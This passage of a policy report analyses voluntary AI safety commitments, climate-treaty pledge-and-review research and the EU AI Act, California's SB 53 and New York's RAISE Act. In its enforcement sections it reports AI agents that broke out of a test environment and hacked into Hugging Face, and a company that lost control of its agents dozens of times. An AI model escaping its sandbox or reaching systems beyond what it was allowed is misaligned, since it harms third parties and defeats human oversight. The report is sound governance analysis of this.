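The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argued that if more Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit, an industry consensus could become an informal route to basic international rules. It noted that a separate set of Chinese AI Safety Commitments used similar language, including promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can do. Two more Chinese companies did sign, but the consensus went little further, as none of the three Chinese signatories had published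 a safety framework by the end of 2025.

Wildeford was also fairly hopeful in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He wrote from the Paris summit, as companies were releasing or updating their frameworks, that voluntary commitments were a better starting point than readers might think, but that stronger measures would soon be necessary.

Another argument is that the Paris Agreement doesn't review everything either. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *The Paris Agreement at Five* criticises it for lacking "first tier" accountability, the scholars Kramarz and Park's term for having to answer for the goals themselves as well as how one pursues them. The global stocktake is not allowed to focus on an individual country or prescribe policies. No official body tells a country that its climate target is too low, so it would be unfair to deny the Seoul commitments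 the label merely because none tells a company that its risk thresholds are too high. The OECD's group analysis somewhat resembles a stocktake, though governments don't have to take account of it in their next commitments.

### The case that the review is missing

Under the Paris Agreement, however, experts review each country's report. Voigt and Gao (2020), in *Accountability in the Paris Agreement*, argue that the agreement's transparency and compliance procedures work together as an "accountability continuum". Foster similarly describes the compliance committee as a backstop to the expert reviews. Voigt now co-chairs that committee, so she is not a detached observer, but countries do go through the procedures she describes.

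The case of the false methane figures shows a gap in the continuum, since a country can refuse to let the committee follow up on the reviewers' findings. Gupta and van Asselt argue more generally that the link between transparency and accountability in climate politics is less straightforward than people have assumed. If that is true of a system with expert reviewers, publishing unreviewed reports about AI is even less likely to hold anyone to account.

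People noticed the problem as soon as companies made the Seoul commitments. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* repeated the news site Ars Technica's remark that it was unclear how companies might be held to account for breaking their promises. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was enthusiastic about the commitments but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety documents said or whether companies were following them. Several groups have since studied the documents line by line, but outsiders still find it hard to tell whether a company has followed its own, as they would in the engineer's case.

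The International Health Regulations, under which states score themselves without review, may be a closer parallel to the Hiroshima framework than the Paris Agreement is. Foster reports that a state faces no clear consequence for sending its scores late or not at all. The number of annual reports still rose from 127 in 2016 to 189 in 2018, before falling to 173 in 2019. Then COVID-19 overwhelmed many countries, including some with high scores. A working group of governments concluded that there had been "a significant disconnect between the actual and perceived levels of preparedness". The Hiroshima framework has the same weakness, and more participation would not fix it.

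The label "pledge-and-review" therefore fits none of the three well. The Seoul commitments are pledges without official review, the Hiroshima framework is public reporting, and the Framework Convention is a treaty whose review procedure does not exist yet. Calling them early forms of pledge-and-review is misleading, because a reader would assume that someone examines what each participant has done. It is reasonable to hope that they will develop into such systems, and the convention may well do so.

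Some proposals for AI would skip pledge-and-review. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews recent ideas for agreements and recommends a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers of those models would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance practices, overseen by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Governments would find such a treaty much harder to agree on than a questionnaire. But auditors with access to the Ruritanian developer's test records could discover that it had skipped the tests, even if no engineer leaked the emails.

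## Does review without penalties change behaviour?

Suppose the Ruritanian developer goes through a year of outside review. Afterwards it publishes test results that it used to keep secret, promises to test its next model for longer, and holds that model back when it fails a test. The first change is more disclosure, the second is a more ambitious promise, and only the third is safer behaviour, though a supporter of review could cite any of them as proof that review works. A company can disclose and promise more without becoming any safer, and a cautious company might hold a model back without telling anyone.

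Most of the research concerns governments, and scholars were already arguing over it in the 1990s.

### Why governments break their promises

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) start from the assumption that governments tend to keep their treaties. Officials have little time to reconsider every obligation, so ministries follow the rule unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. Governments also spend years negotiating treaties to suit their interests, and they feel bound by what they have signed. Chayes and Chayes later expanded this argument in *The New Sovereignty*.

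Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove their assumption that states generally tend to keep treaties. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. The opposite view, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is just as hard to prove. They chose their assumption because they found it more useful for working out how to improve compliance.

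Chayes and Chayes think that governments rarely break treaties on purpose and that most failures to comply have innocent causes. A rule may be so unclear that honest people disagree about what it requires. A government may lack the money or staff to carry it out. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries, which generally couldn't comply without technical help. Large economic changes also take time, so a country may look non-compliant while it is still making them.

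Punishment does little when a country breaks a treaty because it lacks the skills to comply. A fine would not help a ministry that does not know how to measure its country's use of refrigerants, for example. "On Compliance" argues that sanctions are also costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and that some non-compliance should be tolerated, much as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of its 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States. The American government complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

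### Easy promises are easy to keep

In the best-known reply, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed that compliance was generally high but denied that this made enforcement unnecessary.

A high compliance rate may mean only that governments promised little, since they choose which treaties to make and seldom negotiate ones they expect to break. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have made few mistakes because they switched to easier music.

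Downs and colleagues define "depth of cooperation" as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that a deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting and so needs a stronger threat of punishment. In their worked example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if they both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if a country that cheats loses the benefits for two periods. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can support a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the required punishment rises with the size of the cut.

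Some of the treaties they examined were shallow. The SALT II arms treaty allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Economists they cite had concluded that the original Montreal Protocol largely formalized cuts that countries were ready to make anyway.

They also found violations that were hard to excuse. Under a naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced. Japan would have known the ship's size, so neither unclear wording nor lack of capacity is a convincing excuse.

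Oil tankers are a harder case. International rules long limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, but ships exceeded the limits many times over. After 1978 the rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all complied. Inspecting a tank is much easier than catching a ship discharging oil at night, which supports the case for transparency. But Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Inspection probably worked as well as it did because operators stood to lose money if their ships were detained.

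### What would count against each side

Chayes and Chayes treat their general assumption as untestable, but their claims about what causes violations can be tested. Repeated violations of clear rules by governments with enough money, staff and time would count against those claims. The Japanese cruiser is one such case, though a few cases cannot refute a claim about what usually happens.

It would count against Downs and colleagues' argument if many treaties had greatly changed what states did with hardly any enforcement. They acknowledge a few candidates, including the START treaty, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 percent, but they question how much of this change was due to the treaty, since the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. Their argument is weak here because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a determined sceptic could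 claim that almost any well-kept treaty changed little. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

The two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest. Russia's late phase-out of CFCs involved both foreign money and limits on its exports, so either side could cite it as evidence.

For AI companies, the three excuses for non-compliance differ in strength. A leading developer can hardly claim to lack expertise, but it can claim that the wording is unclear, because the Seoul commitments are full of phrases such as "as appropriate". Lack of time may be a fair excuse when nobody has yet worked out how to run a test. Compliance is also weaker evidence of changed behaviour than it is for treaties, because each company writes its own safety framework and can commit to what it already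 does.

### A game with poker chips

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the idea on 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of five for real money. Each student received five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red ones worth a euro each. They could keep the chips or contribute them to the group, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the five players.

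If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above 50, each further chip cut the risk of this loss by 2 percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. In that range, a red chip was worth an average of 45 cents to each player, 40 cents from the reduced risk and 5 cents from the payment. The group gained €2.25, but the student who contributed the chip gave up a euro to get 45 cents. Governments face roughly the same problem in cutting emissions, though the instructions never mentioned climate change.

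Each group first chose a target for its total contribution. The players then announced individual pledges, and finally contributed chips in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, and everyone could see what everyone else did. Some groups played without review. In the others, the players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

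Review raised players' targets and pledges more than their contributions. Groups that held a review after the pledges or at the end set significantly higher targets than groups without one. Pledges were higher whether the review came at either of those points or midway, though some of these differences were only weakly significant. Contributions hardly changed when the review came after the pledges or midway. They were 19 percent higher when it came at the end, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Groups with a review at the end faced an average 62 percent risk of losing the €20, compared with 84 percent for groups without review. With or without review, average contributions fell short of average pledges, which fell short of the targets.

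A review at the end could affect contributions only because players knew it was coming. That is encouraging for anyone designing a follow-up system, but the experiment had only nine or ten groups of each kind. With so few, it could easily miss a modest effect or show a difference that arose by chance.

Midway through, players graded each other on their contributions rather than their pledges. At the end, they gave worse grades to players who had pledged more than to those who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. Players also gave themselves much better grades than their peers gave them. Governments are similarly generous when they score their own readiness for disease outbreaks.

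Free riders greatly reduced their groups' contributions. In the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one player had given five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had more than one such player on average. Players tended to cut back once they saw someone else in their group giving little. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review was harmful and recommended combining it with other measures rather than dropping it.

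### Would voters mind being criticised from abroad?

Governments answer to voters, so foreign criticism might work by changing what voters think. Tingley and Tomz tested this with four survey experiments in the United States between 2018 and 2021, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*.

In the first experiment, all 2,884 participants read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Tingley and Tomz randomly varied what the government did next. Half the participants also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table shows what share approved of the government's conduct.

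| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered most when a government had done something but not enough. Without criticism, a government that made a token effort already got most of the credit for keeping its promise, so full compliance would add only nine points of approval. If other countries criticised a token effort but not full compliance, the gain would be about 30 points. Criticising a government that had done nothing made almost no difference, since few people approved of that anyway.

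The government could also limit the damage by apologising and promising to do more, which shrank the loss of approval for a 5 percent cut from 22 points to eight. Telling other countries to stop meddling did little to help. Democrats responded to criticism more than Republicans did, but approval of the 5 percent cut fell in both groups. Whether the critics were American allies made no significant difference.

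*International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) describes experiments in which public support for emission controls was much higher when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement. A voluntary commitment can therefore affect opinion before anyone reviews it.

These experiments measured opinion in one country. Tingley and Tomz told people about the criticism, but most voters will never hear that a foreign diplomat asked a hard question in a review session. Tingley and Tomz acknowledge this and describe their results as potential effects. A government may also ignore a drop in approval if voters care more about energy prices.

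People who work on climate policy expect criticism to have some influence. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports a survey in which 77 percent of them supported using the Paris reporting system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected this to substantially affect their own country's performance. The respondents know their governments well, but a forecast by people involved in the process is weaker evidence than an observed change in policy.

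### What happened to the climate pledges

By late March 2026, more than 130 countries had submitted national pledges (NDCs) in the latest Paris round, most with targets for 2035. In *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) compared these with the earlier targets for 2030. It found that countries had promised to continue cutting emissions for longer, but not to cut them faster each year.

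This is disappointing because the review cycle is supposed to make each round more ambitious. Countries also had to explain how the global stocktake had informed their new pledges. C2ES's *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* (2025) examined the plans submitted by 21 August 2025 and found inconsistent results. Some countries had used the stocktake's outcome as a framework for their plans, but that does not prove they would have promised less without it.

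A stronger pledge may not require any extra effort. In an earlier round of updates, eleven countries submitted new emissions targets that their existing policies were already on course to meet, according to NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies*. These countries could report a more ambitious pledge and full compliance without changing any policy, which is what Downs and colleagues warned about.

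The institute found the opposite problem in almost a quarter of the countries it analysed, which had raised their targets without adopting enough policies to meet them. *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* (2023) warns that social pressure to look ambitious could make this worse by drawing out pledges that countries are unwilling or unable to fulfil, which would weaken confidence in the whole agreement. The students in Magdeburg similarly pledged more than they delivered.

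It is too early to know how many countries will keep their pledges, since many of the targets are for 2030 or 2035. The results will also be hard to interpret, because emissions can fall when solar panels become cheaper or a recession closes factories, and a country can miss its target after making a real effort. The United States began withdrawing from the Paris Agreement in January 2025 and was out a year later, so its later emissions will be weak evidence of how well review works on members.

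The record on disclosure is better, though disclosure has been slow. SEI's *Turning national climate plans into better instruments of change* reports that under 10 percent of countries submitted new pledges by the original February 2025 deadline. Many more submitted them later, but it is unclear how much the Paris committee's letters contributed.

### Scoring AI companies' promises to the White House

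In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a commitment to "protecting children".

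The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had also had the least time.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where most got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because they give Palantir zero in the text and full marks in the table. Both averages are low, but they may not mean that security was poor. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard their most valuable files, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish this evidence.

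High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models received full marks. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even where the company was doing something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

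The scores therefore measure disclosure much better than conduct. A company would lose points if it ran careful tests but kept them secret, and could gain points by describing an impressive testing programme even if its staff did not follow it. Grades for safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments have the same limitation.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies made them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, but such reports also advertise the models, so a high score may reward a company for something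 it would have done anyway.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about it, partly to show whether they changed their behaviour. The report would help with this if it described practices before and after the commitment, but somebody would still have to check it.

### What this means for AI companies

Results from students in a laboratory may not apply to firms. The students could take home at most €38.50 each, while an AI developer may risk billions and has to answer to investors. The students could also see exactly how many chips everyone had contributed, but outsiders cannot see how thoroughly a company tested a model, so they have less basis for putting pressure on it. But companies meet the same critics, customers and regulators year after year, which could make them care more about a bad grade than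 a student who will never meet the group again.

The lesson about free riders is probably the one that best applies to AI companies. Several of them have made their promises to stop conditional on what competitors do, and the students cut back for a similar reason. If so, reviewing only the companies that volunteer could have a limited effect, however well it is done. The experiment doesn't show how large that effect would be in an industry with a few leading firms.

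Survey experiments on voters are an even weaker guide to how criticism affects companies, which have no electorate, though customers, employees and politicians can all put pressure on them. Tingley and Tomz's results suggest that criticism would hurt a company most when it has done part of what it promised, and that an apology could undo much of the damage. Both are plausible, but researchers would need to test them on the people whose opinions companies care about.

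Some evidence about grading comes from outside AI. Since 2015 Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecommunications and internet companies on how they respect their users' rights. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen, who read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. Kogen concluded that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. This supports the idea that grades help people who want to put pressure on companies, but it doesn't establish that the pressure made companies treat their users better.

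The Japanese companies that reported under the Hiroshima framework said that writing the report had helped them sort out who was responsible for what. This may be a change in how they work, though the only evidence is their own account. Google disclosed more after parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, naming its outside testers. Neither case shows that a company tested a model more carefully or held one back because of a review.

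To detect safer behaviour, researchers would need to observe what companies do as well as count the frameworks they publish. For example, several developers could agree to let an auditor inspect the test records for half of their releases, chosen at random. The auditor would tell the developers which releases had been chosen before testing began. Later, the auditor could open all the records and compare how often staff had skipped or shortened a test in the chosen releases and in the rest. A difference would show that expecting an inspection changed conduct. There may be too few major releases each year for a quick answer, and companies might behave well on all their releases because they had joined the study.

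## Have newer laws added the missing consequences?

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties from the largest developers since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Together these laws cover most of what companies promised at Seoul. But none of them includes an outright ban to match the strictest promise, which was not to develop or release a model whose risks the company could not keep low enough.

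### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act covers many kinds of AI, from border control software to chatbots. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

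Because these duties are so broad, independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework with its own risk levels, shares it with the AI Office, and reports to the office on each model around the time of release. Signing is voluntary, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in some other way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the Act.

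The main duties in California's law, usually called SB 53, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law bans false statements about those risks and protects employees who report dangers.

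New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. The legislature passed a stricter version in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists lower penalties and a $500 million revenue threshold among the agreed changes.

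| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A summary of training data | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
| What they report to officials | Serious incidents, and documents on request | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from using models internally | Safety incidents, within 72 hours, and disclosure statements |
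| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement begins | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
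| Early December 2026 | Formal requests for information sent, no known fine | In force, no known penalty | Amended, not yet in force |

The division of work in New York is not entirely clear. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) assigns enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to the new office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), written after the final amendments, says the department also has broad enforcement powers and can make rules.

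The penalties differ greatly in size. If the Ruritanian developer had a turnover of €10 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €300 million, while California could seek $1 million for each violation. Several violations could add up, but the company would take in enough revenue to pay for one in less than an hour.

The EU also delayed part of the AI Act in 2026, but not its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. However, developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act. The longer delays apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit.

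### Attempts to override the states

State laws in the United States have a less certain future. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. It directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, but only Congress or a judge can set them aside. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the state with the most to lose because it had passed more AI laws than any other.

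Members of Congress have drafted bills that would add consequences, but neither appears to have become law by early December. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Under the Senate draft, developers would lose some state duties and face a stronger federal power than any state now has.

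### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had extra questions to answer.

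The Paris committee also starts by sending letters, but its members could not even agree to name the governments that ignored them. The AI Office can fine a company that doesn't answer or gives misleading answers. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to the EU market, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen quotes his remarks from the news agency AFP in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

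The office is not known to have done any of these things yet, and it may struggle to do them often. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also depends on companies and other informants to report problems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports his criticism and describes three new complaint channels: one for the public, one for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a confidential one for people who work with model providers.

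If the Ruritanian developer offers its model in the EU, the engineer whose emails show that it skipped its tests could now send those emails to the AI Office. The office could demand the test records and fine the developer if they confirmed that it had skipped the tests. It would not have to act, but nobody has these powers under the Seoul commitments or the Hiroshima framework.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta also announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

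The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices in question. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published reports on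 the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If this is true, even a subpoena does not guarantee that a regulator sees what happened.

This is the most serious enforcement action so far against a company that signed at Seoul, but it may reveal little about SB 53. The complaint's title page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case. The state could have brought much of the same suit without any AI law, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't apply may be deceiving its customers. A voluntary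 promise can therefore have legal consequences once a company repeats it in public.

### An early test of SB 53

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has made a complaint that does fall under SB 53. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. The framework says OpenAI will give each new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleges three violations, counting a preview version.

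OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had published evaluations under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would help its case somewhat, but SB 53 also requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

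There is no known ruling on the allegation, but it is easier to judge than the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro because an outsider can compare the promised tiers with the published documents, and the attorney general can sue if they don't match.

### The Seoul commitments, one by one

New York's duties will be close to California's, so the table compares only the EU and California. "Through the code" means the duty appears in the Code of Practice, which a company doesn't have to follow if it complies in another way.

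| Seoul commitment | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, by the company's own published method |
| II. Set thresholds | Through the code | Yes, in the framework |
| III. Describe safeguards | Yes, and reduce the risks too | Yes, in the framework |
| IV. Plan for a breached threshold, and stop if necessary | Through the code | Only if the company's framework says so |
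| V. Keep improving risk assessment | No separate duty | No, but a yearly review of the framework |
| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | Through the code | Partly, as the framework must describe internal governance |
| VII. Inform the public and trusted actors | Mostly the AI Office, less so the public | Yes, both |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Through the code | Yes, in the framework and in reports on new models |

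European law requires companies to reduce risks, but much of the resulting paperwork goes only to officials. California law requires companies to publish far more, but beyond that it mainly requires them to follow what they have published. As the Midas Project's founder pointed out to Fortune, companies choose those rules themselves.

California also turned a statement in the introduction to the Seoul text into a legal duty. Companies had said they would publish updates to their approaches and give their reasons, and a large developer that materially changes its framework now has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks without a clear explanation in 2025, they departed from a voluntary text. Under SB 53, a similar change could bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

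### The promise not to develop or deploy

No law in the table turns the second half of commitment IV into a plain prohibition. The safety chapter of the EU code comes closest. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As in the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own criteria, but it has to explain them to a regulator that can disagree.

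If the company goes ahead anyway, the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. This power can stop a release, or at least reverse one in Europe, but it comes late in the process. It covers models on the EU market, and it is less clear what the Commission could do about a dangerous model that a company keeps in its own laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models of that kind. Withdrawal also does little once people have downloaded an open model.

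Under SB 53, California cannot block a model. A company that promises in its framework to pause must keep that promise, but it can remove it if it publishes its reasons. SB 53 had been in force for weeks when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with that law, so the commitment it dropped may never have been enforceable.

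Legislators in both states had tried to go further. Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed contained a similar ban, but Governor Hochul insisted on changes that removed it.

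### Signatories that these laws miss

The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. That includes Chinese and Emirati signatories if they do business there. But the strictest rules usually don't apply to models trained with less computing power, and companies do not always reveal how much they used.

SB 53 probably covers fewer of these companies. Inflection AI and Magic are unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. IBM and Samsung earn many times that amount but may not have trained a large enough model. California would also have trouble enforcing a penalty against Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI or the Technology Innovation Institute if they had no staff or property in the state. South Korea's own AI law took effect in January 2026, so Samsung and Naver have some duties at home.

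This leaves a gap where the voluntary system was already weakest, because most of these companies had not published a safety framework. Mistral had not published one either, but it is based in France and cannot easily avoid the AI Act. Even so, the Act may only lead Mistral to submit its framework to the AI Office, not to publish it.

### Hiroshima reports and the Framework Convention

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 lets a company submit its Hiroshima report in place of the documents the law requires, and the RAISE Act is not known to do so. The closest link is the AI Act's requirement that the AI Office take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice. The Hiroshima code is one such approach, but a report under it does not count toward a company's legal obligations.

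A regulator could in principle accept parts of a report, such as the description of a company's internal governance, to reduce duplication. Accepting more would be unwise because the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Authorities could also use the reports against the companies that wrote them. If the Ruritanian developer falsely told the OECD that it tests every model and used that claim to sell its products, a consumer protection authority might treat the report as evidence of deception.

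The Framework Convention is linked more directly to the AI Act because, according to Overheid.nl, the EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies through the Act. Any penalty would therefore come from European or national authorities under European law. If a company's hiring software discriminated against women, the Conference of the Parties could discuss how the EU applies the convention, but it could not fine the company.

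The rules on high-risk systems matter most here because those systems are used to make decisions about people's jobs, benefits and asylum claims. The EU has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. National authorities were not ready in any case. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact, according to 高. The delay does little harm to follow-up under the convention, since the EU's first report cannot be due before April 2029. By then the EU should have at least a few months of enforcement to describe.

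### Did the voluntary promises lead to the laws?

On one reading, voluntary commitments were a first step toward binding law. Companies worked out what a safety framework looks like, outsiders found the weak points, and legislators then made the practice compulsory. The findings in California's *SB 53* (2025) support this reading. The legislature noted that major developers had already adopted and published such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. It is hard to imagine a law requiring companies to publish and follow their own frameworks if no company had ever written one.

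The same finding can also support the opposite reading, that law came because voluntary reporting had failed. But lawmakers had begun work before Seoul. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day companies announced the Seoul commitments. SB 1047 was before California's legislature three months earlier. Several companies had by then made voluntary commitments to the White House, but the Seoul commitments came after the bill.

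Other motives are well documented. SB 53 adopts key elements of a report by a group of experts in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy organisations as the bill's sponsors. When Newsom signed it, he cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

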